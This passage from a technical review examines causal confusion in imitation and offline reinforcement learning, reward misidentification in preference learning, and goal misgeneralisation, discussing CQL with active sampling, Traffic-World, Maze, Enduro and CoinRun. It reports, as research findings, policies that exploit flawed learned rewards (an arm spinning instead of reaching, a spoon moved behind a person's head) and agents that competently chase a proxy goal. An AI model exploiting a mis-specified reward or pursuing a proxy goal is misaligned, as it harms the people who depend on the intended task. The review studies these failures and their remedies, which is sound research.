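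In Hopper, this change raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though the prediction error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.0009 to 0.0095. Also penalizing the amount of information the encoder passes on raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. This remedy is offline because it trains only on the demonstrations, but the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature.

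### A larger set of Atari games

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) extended the Atari construction to 27 games in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They printed the previous action on the screen, used the original games as the control, and trained by behavioural cloning on 20 or 50 demonstrations per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, plain cloning averaged 73.2% with the previous action on screen and 82.0% without it.

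Results for individual games varied considerably around the average. Plain cloning scored lower with the cue in 18 games, higher in eight, and the same in one. The eight include Enduro and UpNDown, two of the three games in which de Haan and colleagues had found the cue harmful. The two studies used different demonstrations, and Park and colleagues gave the policy one frame at a time instead of two. The harm from a cue therefore seems to depend on the data and input format as well as the game.

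Their method, OREO, makes it harder for a policy to depend on any single object. An autoencoder assigns each region of the image one of 512 codes, and regions that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. During training, the method hides all regions with a given code half the time, so the policy must learn to act without the printed number, or without the paddles. OREO needs no new episodes and no knowledge of which object is misleading.

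OREO averaged 105.6% with the cue and 114.9% without it. It improved on plain cloning by 32.4 points with the cue and 32.9 points without it, so most of its benefit is unrelated to the added cue. The cue lowered OREO's average by 9.3 points and plain cloning's by 8.8.

Park and colleagues attribute the gain in the original games to misleading features that occur there naturally. They have some evidence for this in Pong, where the scoreboard is such a feature. A policy trained with the scoreboard covered also played well with it visible, while a policy trained on the normal image did poorly in both conditions. But hiding parts of the input often helps a network with few training examples, even when the data has no misleading features, and the average scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

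### Changing the cue at test time

A policy that relies on a cue can still benefit from it if the cue remains during the test. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) changed the cue between training and testing. In one version, the observation included the previous action during training, but random noise replaced it during the test. In the other, a flag turned on during training whenever the robot exceeded a certain speed, which was correlated with high reward, but the flag stayed off throughout the test.

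The dataset had only 200 recorded state-action pairs, too few for plain behavioral cloning to reveal much harm from the action cue, because the cloned policy had not learned the task even without it. In Hopper, the cloned policy scored 127 without any cue and 209 with the action cue, while the expert scored 3,570.

The informative results come from generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. This method trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the network mistakes one for the other. The agent learns by interaction, so the results do not concern offline training. The table gives its average return over five training runs:

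| Robot | No added cue | Previous action, replaced by noise in the test | Speed flag, off in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,506 | 579 | 1,733 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,059 | 1,367 | 2,492 |
| Walker2d | 3,847 | 2,052 | 2,628 |

De Haan and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that causal confusion was not a problem for GAIL, because its training curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. The different tests may explain the disagreement. An agent that learns by interaction sees its own previous action throughout training, and can learn a policy that works as long as the cue keeps behaving the same way. Replacing the cue with noise exposes this dependence. It is also a harsher test, because the agent receives combinations of readings it has never seen.

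Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by planning at test time. Their agent simulates several candidate actions over multiple steps and takes the one with the highest estimated return. In Hopper with the action cue, planning raised the return from 579 to 1,717, but it requires a simulator as well as the interactive training.

### Intervening before the recording

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) moved the intervention to when the demonstrations are made. They again showed the previous action, but as a color or a position rather than a printed number. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a square in the corner of the image changed from green to red depending on the last force on the cart. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot encoded the last two motor commands. For the control, they covered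 the corner with a white square.

Their method requires the designer to randomise the starting state of each demonstration. It then compares the first image with the starting state and with the expert's next few actions, and hides any element of the image, such as the colour of the square, that is statistically independent of every state variable. The reasoning is that the expert responds only to the underlying state, so an element that carries no information about the state cannot cause the expert's actions. The test would fail later in an episode, when the colour and the state both depend on earlier actions, but at the first step there are no earlier actions and the designers set the colour at random.

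The policies learned by behavioural cloning from 1,000 expert trajectories in CartPole and 2,000 in Reacher. In both tasks, the policy with the automatic mask did much better than plain cloning and came close to the policy with the white square, although a gap remained in Reacher. The method needs neither rewards nor an expert who answers questions. But it does not work on arbitrary existing datasets, because someone has to choose the starting states before recording begins.

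### Misleading features in learned rewards

The same ambiguity can affect a reward function. In preference-based reward learning, a network receives pairs of trajectories with a label for the better one, and learns rewards that explain the labels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used the standard model, in which the probability that trajectory $B$ is preferable to trajectory $A$ is

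$$P(A\prec B)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. The reward network trains on a fixed dataset. A policy then trains on the learned reward by interaction, so this is not offline reinforcement learning either.

The three tasks were Reacher, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of noise, and the labels came from the true reward function. To diagnose misidentification, Tien and colleagues first confirmed that the learned reward predicted held-out labels accurately. They then measured how well a policy trained on the learned reward performed under the true reward. Finally, they checked whether this policy scored higher under the learned reward than a policy trained on the true reward. If it did, the problem was the learned reward and not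 a failure to maximise it.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. In Reacher, a policy that folded the arm and spun scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

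The feeding task shows how a natural feature becomes misleading. In most recorded trajectories, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position change together in the data. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

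These failures occurred even with 52,326 labelled pairs. More pairs of the same kind would add few examples of a spoon behind the head, so Tien and colleagues stress data coverage and collecting more feedback during learning.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped considerably. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, but the standard observation also includes joint angles and velocities. Performance fell almost linearly as more of these irrelevant features were included. Such failures may differ in size for an offline learner, because in these experiments training could steer the policy toward states where the learned reward was wrong, whereas CQL's penalty discourages actions that the data do not support.

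### Benefits and costs of an added cue

Designers who add a cue to a dataset know that it is irrelevant to the task. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues checked whether their method had found the right variables by varying the parts of the compressed image that it had classified as irrelevant. The printed digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place. An added cue also allows a clean control, because it can be removed without losing anything the task requires. Wen and colleagues had no such control, since removing the earlier frame also removed information about velocity.

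The drawback of an artificial cue is that it may be easier to separate from the rest of the observation than a natural one. Dropout, which randomly blanks inputs during training, improved on plain cloning when de Haan and colleagues applied it to MountainCar and Hopper with the previous action added to the observation. When Wen and colleagues applied it to earlier frames, it did worse than plain two-frame cloning in five of six tasks. De Haan and colleagues' own remedy, given 100 interactions with the environment, also did worse than two-frame cloning in all four of those tasks where Wen and colleagues tested it. In these frame histories, the same joint positions carry both the previous action and the velocity, so blanking any single variable cannot remove the cue.

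Tien and colleagues' tasks have a known ground truth without adding an artificial feature. The irrelevant inputs are part of the normal observation and can be identified from the formula for the true reward. However, the task designer has less control over how closely the features correlate, because that depends on the recorded behaviour.

Learners do not always rely on an added cue. Adding one did not lower the score in nine of Park and colleagues' 27 games, and Gupta and colleagues later found this kind of confusion in only a few of 20 Atari games under CQL. Researchers cannot use a dataset to test a remedy for causal confusion if the cue does no harm there.

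## Three datasets built for offline reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues trained policies by offline reinforcement learning, unlike the early imitation and reward-learning studies. They used CQL on three causally ambiguous datasets, which come from a traffic-light grid-world, a maze and a car-racing game. In the 2022 workshop version of their paper, they describe their work as the first study of causal confusion in offline reinforcement learning.

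Several researchers had reduced causal confusion in imitation learning by giving more weight to the recorded examples that break the misleading correlation. Since they added no data, the existing data must have contained enough information for a better policy. Gupta and colleagues infer that causal confusion may come mainly from the optimisation, in which rare examples carry too little weight. The earlier remedies also required someone to know the spurious feature in advance, so Gupta and colleagues asked whether the learner's errors or uncertainty could be used to identify the informative examples instead.

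### Traffic-World

Traffic-World is a small grid with a road and a traffic light. It builds on an environment that Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, a study of agents that learn by interaction. The agent starts on the left, behind a random arrangement of other vehicles, and must pass the light to reach a goal on the right.

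The dataset contains 7,000 episodes. To produce them, Gupta and colleagues first trained a driver by letting it interact with the environment. An agent in this task can collect many penalties before it earns its first reward, and the driver initially learned to dither on the spot until the episode ended, so they added rewards that steered it towards the goal.

The data were skewed by making the light less likely to turn red as the agent approached it. In most episodes the light stays green. In some it is red and the agent waits behind the vehicle in front. The light turns red with the agent at the head of the queue in only a couple of episodes. An agent can therefore do well by following the vehicle in front and ignoring the light.

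They also added a tile to the top-left corner of the image. Like a brake light, it turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front has stopped or cannot move, and is grey otherwise. A policy that stops on yellow and drives on grey takes the optimal action for 98% of the data points.

The other 2% include at least two kinds of disambiguating example. In one, the driver is at the head of the queue and stops at a red light while the tile is grey. In the other, the vehicle in front has stopped a little way ahead and the tile is yellow, but the driver still moves forward one cell to close the gap. The second kind is evidence against relying on the tile, but it contains no information about red lights. Episodes in this task last about 20 to 30 steps, so 2% of the data is roughly 2,800 to 4,200 steps, and a couple of episodes can supply only a small part of these. The agent may therefore get far more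 evidence about the tile than about the light.

The reported score is the average reward over the four fixed test scenarios. The last two columns of the table are inferred from the scenario descriptions and give the likely behaviour of a policy that follows only the tile and of one that ignores both the tile and the light and only avoids hitting the vehicle in front.

| Scenario | Situation | Right behaviour | Policy that follows the tile | Policy that only avoids collisions |
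|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple-green-with-tile | Clear road, green light, yellow tile | Drive on | Waits | Drives on |
| simple-red-no-tile | Clear road, red light, grey tile | Stop | Runs the light | Runs the light |
| traffic-light-switches-with-tile | Traffic ahead, light turns red as the agent reaches it | Wait for green | Runs the light once the vehicle ahead drives off | Runs the light |
| always-green-with-tile | Traffic ahead, light always green | Follow the traffic | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |

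The tile-follower succeeds only in the last scenario, which is the common case in the data. The two scenarios with a red light don't distinguish reliance on the tile from ignorance of the traffic light. Only the first scenario does, and its result is lost in the average over all four. A separate score for each scenario would have shown which fault an agent had.

The control makes up for some of this. It uses the same data with the tile missing from the images, so any difference between the two agents is evidence of the tile's effect. When both agents trained on uniformly sampled data, where every recorded transition was equally likely to enter a training batch, the agent with the tile took about four times as many gradient steps (updates of the network's weights) to reach the control agent's solution. Here the tile only delayed learning, as happened with the simple traffic-light learner that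 saw 20 mismatched examples in 1,000.

### The skewed Maze

The second dataset comes from Maze, a game in Procgen, which is a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching the goal. Langosco and colleagues had used the same game, with the goal always at the top right, to study agents trained by interaction.

For the offline version, Gupta and colleagues recorded a trained agent from that earlier study in 6,000 episodes with the goal at the top right and 200 with the goal at a random location. These counts are from the main text. The appendix swaps them, which is almost certainly an error, because the main text describes the top-right goal as the common case and explains the training curves on that basis. Episodes with random goals make up 3.2% of the total, so the ambiguity is partial, unlike in the original experiment.

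The spurious feature here is a location, which cannot be removed from the image as the tile could. The design instead uses two sets of tests, one with the goal at the top right and one with random goals. An agent that fails with random goals may be confused about the goal or bad at mazes. If it reliably reaches the top-right corner of unfamiliar mazes, it can evidently navigate, so confusion is the more likely explanation.

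The results fit this reading. Agents that scored differently on random goals did about equally well when the goal was at the top right. The weaker agents still reached the top-right corner of hard mazes, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that these agents were confused only about the goal's location.

Another possible explanation is that the agent recognises the goal but doesn't know how to get there, because the 200 random-goal episodes are also its only examples of routes to other parts of the maze. Counting how often failing agents end up at the top right when the goal is elsewhere would help to settle this, as would training an agent on 6,200 random-goal episodes, the natural control. The published results include neither test.

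Maze also shows how a test that copies the training data can mislead. On a mixture like the training set, an agent that always goes to the top right would average about 9.7 points out of 10. Gupta and colleagues note that the reward on such a mixture would have levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 gradient steps, because performance on the fixed goal peaks there. Stopping training then would have left an agent that still did poorly on random goals.

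### Enduro with the previous action on screen

For the third dataset, Gupta and colleagues wanted a larger existing record with more realistic noise, so they used Atari games. The cue was the player's previous action printed on the image, as in the early imitation-learning studies. They chose this cue because robot recordings have a similar structure. A robot's body changes little from one moment to the next, so its successive actions are highly predictable.

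They trained CQL agents with and without the printed action on 20 games, using uniform sampling. The agents showed causal confusion in only a few games. They chose Enduro, in which the player earns points by overtaking cars on a winding road, because the printed action consistently slowed learning in that game and lowered the final reward.

Enduro is a sensible choice for testing a remedy, which requires a game where the problem does harm. But it is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, and if the runs used to select it also supplied the reported results, the size of the effect is probably somewhat inflated. The result from all 20 games is better evidence of frequency, and it suggests that printing the previous action often does CQL little harm. Even in Enduro, the cue does not always hurt performance, as the conflicting results for cloned policies show.

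The CQL loss offers a possible reason for the mixed results. For a single recorded action $a$, the conservatism penalty can be rewritten as

$$\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)=-\log\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

The right side is the behavioural-cloning loss of a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. CQL therefore contains a cloning term, and using a cue that predicts the recorded action lowers this term, as in imitation learning. The other part of the loss fits rewards and future values, and the previous action may help very little in predicting those. The cue's effect on the policy would then depend on the balance between the two parts, which can differ from game to game. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

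### Choosing which transitions to train on

The remedy they tested is active sampling. The dataset and the loss stay the same, but some transitions enter the training batches more often than others. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train for one pass through the data with uniform sampling, because the scores of an untrained network are unreliable.
2. Give every transition $i$ in the dataset a score $c_i$.
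3. Turn the scores into probabilities, $p_i=c_i/\sum_j c_j$.
4. Draw a batch with these probabilities and take a gradient step on the CQL loss.
5. Repeat step 4, and recompute all the scores after every few gradient steps (four in Traffic-World, eight in Maze and Enduro).

For example, if 2% of the transitions are disambiguating and score ten times as high as the rest, their share of each batch rises from 2% to about 17%. In a batch of 512, the size used for Traffic-World, that means about 87 disambiguating transitions instead of 10.

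One of the scores Gupta and colleagues compared is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the network's value for the recorded action and its bootstrapped target. They took the idea from Prioritised Experience Replay, a sampling method for agents that learn by interaction. A network that relies on the tile should have large errors on transitions where the tile is misleading.

The alternative is to measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of Q-networks that train on the same transitions but bootstrap from their own estimates. Where the networks disagree, the data has not yet settled the answer. Comparing raw Q-values would be misleading, because each network can drift up or down as a whole without changing its choice of action. The score therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the network's average for that state:

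$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}Q(s,a')\,\frac{e^{Q(s,a')}}{\sum_{a''}e^{Q(s,a'')}}$$

The score is the variance of $A(s,a)$ across the ensemble. Variance-data uses the recorded action as $a$, and Variance-greedy uses the action with the highest Q-value.

An invented example with three networks and two actions shows why the correction matters:

| State | Q-values for (stop, drive) in the three networks | Variance of Q(drive) | Variance of the advantage of driving |
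|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2), (4, 5), (7, 8) | 6.00 | 0 |
| Second | (5, 4), (4, 5), (4.5, 4.5) | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In the first state, all three networks rate driving higher by the same margin, and their raw values differ only by an offset. In the second, they differ on which action is best. Using the variance of the raw values would focus training on the first state, while using the variance of the advantage focuses it on the second.

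Ensemble uncertainty identifies disambiguating examples only if the networks disagree about them. If every network has learned to rely on the tile to the same degree, they will all be wrong and the variance of their predictions will be small. The TD error would still be large, because it compares the prediction with the recorded outcome.

Gupta and colleagues checked this in Traffic-World. After one pass of uniform training, they computed the Variance-data scores for all transitions and looked at one rare case, in which the tile is yellow but the driver moves forward to close a gap. These transitions scored in the 98th percentile, so the ensemble was already uncertain about them and active sampling would select them often. The check does not cover the red light at the head of the queue, which is rarer and is the event that reveals the traffic rule.

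In the appendix they also connect the method to the estimation of treatment effects. In medicine, the effect of a treatment $t$ on an outcome $Y$, for patients with characteristics $x$, is

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,t=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,t=0].$$

If the action is the treatment, the state is the patient and the return is the outcome, then the advantage resembles a treatment effect, because it compares an action with the policy's average behaviour. Sampling where the advantage is uncertain can then make estimates of the effects of actions more accurate. This affects the tile only indirectly, because the advantage measures the effect of stopping or driving in a given state. The tile loses its influence when accurate estimates in the mismatched states contradict it.

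### Gains from active sampling

In Traffic-World, agents trained on the ambiguous data with active sampling did about as well as the uniformly trained agent without the tile. The variance-based versions found a good solution quickly. Some runs that used the TD error found one very early, but results varied so much between runs that the average reward stayed below the maximum.

In Maze, active sampling matched uniform sampling's best score in half the training steps. Final rewards with random goals were similar. Variance-based sampling also reached the uniform agent's best score in less wall-clock time, even with the time needed to score the whole dataset.

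Final reward improved most in Enduro, where the active versions scored about 40% higher than uniform sampling when both trained with the printed action. Scoring transitions by TD error and by variance led to similar rewards, but scoring by TD error took twice as long. A variant that reduced the computation for scoring by rescoring only the transitions in the current batch reached a slightly lower final reward and needed twice as many gradient steps, because many of its scores were out of date.

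It is less clear whether these gains come from reduced causal confusion. The experiments test uniform sampling with and without the cue, but active sampling only with it. If active sampling speeds up CQL on any dataset, it would also do so here, regardless of the cue. This is a real possibility, because Park and colleagues' remedy helped as much on Atari without the printed action as with it. The Traffic-World check on rare examples supports the intended mechanism, but Enduro has no comparable check.

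Gupta and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the Enduro data. The table gives the rewards, as Gupta and colleagues report them in the proceedings:

| Share of the data | Uniform | Variance-data | Variance-greedy | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

All three active versions do better with 70% of the data than uniform sampling does with 90%, and Gupta and colleagues report that these versions also beat uniform sampling on the full dataset. Variance-data does better with half the data than uniform sampling does with 90%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that simply collecting more data is unlikely to resolve causal confusion if the distribution stays skewed.

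The table supports the first half of that argument, about the value of better sampling, more than the second. Under uniform sampling, the reward rises by 40% from the smallest subset to the largest without levelling off. A larger subset also contains more disambiguating examples, even if their share stays the same. There are no matching runs without the printed action, so the rise could reflect less confusion or just more examples of good driving.

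Gupta and colleagues also tested in Enduro whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better sampling. They trained a three-network ensemble and a ten-network ensemble on identical transitions, selected by only one of the two. When the larger ensemble selected them, even the smaller one learned faster, although it ended at a lower reward than the larger one. When the smaller ensemble selected them, the larger one took longer to reach its best reward. The comparison is well designed because it separates the benefit of better-chosen examples from the benefit of having more networks to act with. The difference shrank when both ensembles began with a longer period of uniform training, probably because that training had already improved the smaller ensemble's estimates.

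Active sampling also sometimes made training unstable in Traffic-World and Maze, where episodes are short and rewards rare. With the TD error and Variance-data, repeatedly drawing the same transition could make the Q-values of neighbouring steps explode. Limiting the size of each update partly helped. Scoring whole episodes, for example by their highest-scoring transition, made training much more stable but added settings for the designer to choose.

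### The learner, the runs and the checkpoints

All the results come from CQL with a small set of possible actions. Gupta and colleagues distinguish pessimistic offline algorithms that penalise departures from the recorded actions, such as CQL, from those that lower their estimates where they are uncertain. They left the second kind to future work, along with continuous actions such as steering angles. The results may not carry over to uncertainty-based methods, where disagreement between networks would make the agent avoid an action as well as attract more training.

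They also point out that their environments contain little noise. If a reward is partly random, as with a slot machine, its TD error stays large however often the agent trains on it, so sampling by TD error would waste training steps. The disagreement between networks should shrink once they have learned the average reward. Similar results in Enduro therefore do not show that the two scores are interchangeable in noisier data.

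The CQL settings favour the baseline, if anything, because Gupta and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and penalty strength for uniform sampling and then reused those values for active sampling. Both conditions used ensembles of the same size, so active sampling did not benefit from extra networks.

The experiments used seven random seeds for Traffic-World and nine for Maze and Enduro. The curves show the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs. This keeps one lucky run from dominating the average, but it also hides rare failures. If one of seven agents remained fully confused, its score would be discarded. This is a significant omission for causal confusion, because the worst run may matter most in deployment.

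The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent from some point in training, affects the interpretation more. Gupta and colleagues treat the checkpoint with the highest reward in the test environments as the point of convergence. They count one method as better than another only if its lead lasts for at least two further evaluations. They use the peak because CQL's performance often declines after it, and because the tests in Traffic-World and Maze are deterministic, so a high score there is not due to luck. They also cite earlier offline work that reports the best checkpoint.

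But a developer who has only the recorded data cannot select a checkpoint this way. Although training is offline in these experiments, the tests used to choose a checkpoint require interaction with the environment and, in Traffic-World and Maze, knowledge of the spurious feature. The reported scores are therefore those of the best agent to appear during training, which may not be the agent a developer would keep.

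This makes the delays more serious than they appear. Every dataset is only partly ambiguous, and uniform sampling eventually performed about as well as the alternatives in Traffic-World and Maze. But in practice someone has to decide when to stop training, and ordinary performance levels off long before the causal confusion is resolved. A delay can also become permanent if the penalty begins to damage the Q-function after a certain amount of training, because a slow learner may start to decline before it has learned from the rare examples. This might explain part of the lower final reward in Enduro, although the experiments do not isolate this effect.

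### Resampling in other imbalanced datasets

Sampling by TD error has also made CQL worse. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, trained it on recordings from AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Their data contained many poor trajectories near the start and few good ones near the goal. As expected, TD errors were larger in the rarely visited area. But sampling transitions by TD error lowered performance, even at the mildest level of imbalance.

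Jiang and colleagues suggest that resampling distorts the behaviour policy that CQL tries to stay close to. Suppose the dataset contains 90 examples of braking and 10 of accelerating in some state. If each accelerating example scores nine times as high as each braking example, both actions appear equally often in the batches, and the penalty is computed as if they were equally common in the dataset. The distortion also shifts during training as the errors change.

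AntMaze has no deliberately misleading feature, so the result does not contradict the gains in Traffic-World or Enduro. But it shows that resampling can do harm even when large TD errors mark the right examples. The unstable Q-values in Traffic-World and Maze suggest a similar risk.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023) reports more encouraging results for non-uniform sampling in general, with gains on 72 imbalanced datasets and three offline algorithms. Its method favours good trajectories in datasets full of poor ones. This is a different problem from spurious features, since a good trajectory can be just as ambiguous as a bad one. The evidence on causal confusion is narrow by comparison, covering fewer datasets and algorithms.

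### Later benchmarks with their own tasks

Gupta and colleagues have released their code, but two later groups with related aims built new tasks. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six tasks built on MiniGrid, which Traffic-World also uses. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success. In the other three tasks, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of the training environments.

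Like Tien and colleagues, they study preference-based reward learning, so their results do not directly test offline reinforcement learning. Two findings are still relevant to active sampling. The methods differed mainly in how many of the five runs learned the wrong goal. In a task with lava, the standard method had an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed. When outcomes split like this, seven or nine runs give only a rough estimate of how often a method fails.

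Chen and colleagues also found that choosing informative examples does not always help. They tested two existing methods for selecting which recordings to compare, and neither was reliably better than the standard method. Their own method, which places each selected recording in a complete ranking, averaged 17.65 in the lava task with a standard deviation of 1.97. Unlike active sampling, their method obtains new information, because someone has to supply the preferences.

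*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces 12 "confounded" Atari games, built in the opposite way to the Enduro dataset. The games mask parts of the image that the recorded player could see, which creates a hidden confounder instead of a visible cue.

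## Agents trained by interaction on ambiguous tasks

An agent that learns by interaction faces the same ambiguity as an offline learner if two features coincide in all its training environments. Experiments with such environments are relevant to offline benchmarks because they confound the same kinds of features and use the same tests to distinguish them. They also cover a wider range of ambiguity than Gupta and colleagues' three datasets, with disambiguating examples making up 0% to 10% of the training levels.

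The main difference is that the agent's own exploration can produce disambiguating examples. In Suau's Key2Door task, for example, an agent that moves at random early in training sometimes reaches the door without the key. But exploration helps only if the environment contains situations where the features don't coincide. If the reward is in the same corner in every level, exploration cannot separate its position from its appearance.

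A game that generates levels at random also keeps producing new disambiguating examples throughout training, whereas an offline dataset contains a fixed number.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

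The coin had some influence on the agents' behavior. A policy that cannot see the coin will still hit it by accident sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such a policy would miss it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed far fewer coins in the tests, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

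In the maze that Gupta and colleagues later adapted for offline training, the goal was a piece of cheese in the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues varied the ambiguity in another way, by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarging the region step by step. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Even a small region puts the cheese outside the exact corner in many episodes, but an agent that heads for the corner loses little reward in them because it still ends up close to the cheese.

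A similar change worked better in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere in the level.

To call such a failure goal misgeneralisation, a researcher has to show that the agent is still competent. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would take the path seen in the test with the probability that an arbitrary policy would. In a small grid-world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness for a path that led to the goal's old location, and 6.7% for a policy that had memorised one route and became stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

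Different parts of the same agent can also learn different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm in which one output of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the expected return. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate peaked just in front of it. But the actor had learned to move right, and the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there.

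This particular split cannot occur in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, because their agents act directly on the Q-values. It could occur in offline algorithms that train a separate policy network, so inspecting the learned values cannot replace testing behaviour.

### How the share of disambiguating levels affects the goal

Langosco and colleagues tested no share of disambiguating examples between 0 and 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares from 0.001% to 10%. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of optimal on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. A distinguishing level serves as a disambiguating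 example in training and as a distinguishing test in evaluation.

The training levels come from a mixture of two level generators,

$$\Lambda_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{non-distinguishing}}+\alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{distinguishing}},$$

so $\alpha$ is the share of disambiguating levels. Ordinary training maximises the average return over this mixture. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may stop at one that pursues the proxy everywhere. Unlike Friedl and colleagues' lemma on goal-environment ambiguity, this result covers partial ambiguity, but it too proves only that the failure is possible.

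The experiments used three tasks in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. All test levels came from the distinguishing generator. The last column gives the approximate value of $\alpha$ at which ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the mixture, began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
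| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues took two further measurements, which ruled out poor maze-solving as the cause of the low scores in these tests. The agents earned high returns in non-distinguishing levels at every value of $\alpha$ below 1. The researchers also scored the agents' behaviour in the distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, although no agent had trained on that reward. In the cheese tasks, this proxy return was 1 for reaching the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy reward is hard to define, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying, since more than three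 are useless when there are only three chests. The proxy return was high where the true return was low, so the agents could still navigate the mazes but went to the wrong place.

A 1% share still amounts to many levels, because the published settings imply about 1.6 million training levels per agent in the cheese tasks. This means that agents in Cheese in the Corner still went to the corner after training on roughly 15,000 levels in which the cheese was usually elsewhere. The offline Maze dataset has far fewer random-goal episodes (200), but the learners and mazes differ too much to compare the two counts directly.

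In Cheese on a Dish with $\alpha$ at 0.1%, extending ordinary training beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually overcame the problem. At lower values of $\alpha$, ordinary training still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the alternative methods did within 200 million.

The threshold also depends on how the observation encodes the spurious feature. The mouse observes a stack of grids, each showing one kind of object. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, six identical grids show the dish's position and only one shows the cheese's, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a clear case of misgeneralisation. With a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of $\alpha$. Like the rescaled tile in the traffic-light example, the extra grids add no information, but they change how many disambiguating levels the agent needs.

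### Selecting levels by regret

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested is to train more often on levels where the agent falls short. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that goes to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret, so an adversary that picks high-regret levels will pick those that distinguish going to the corner from going to the cheese. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mixture of levels at deployment. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, that the adversary can reach every kind of level, and that the reward is correct in rare levels.

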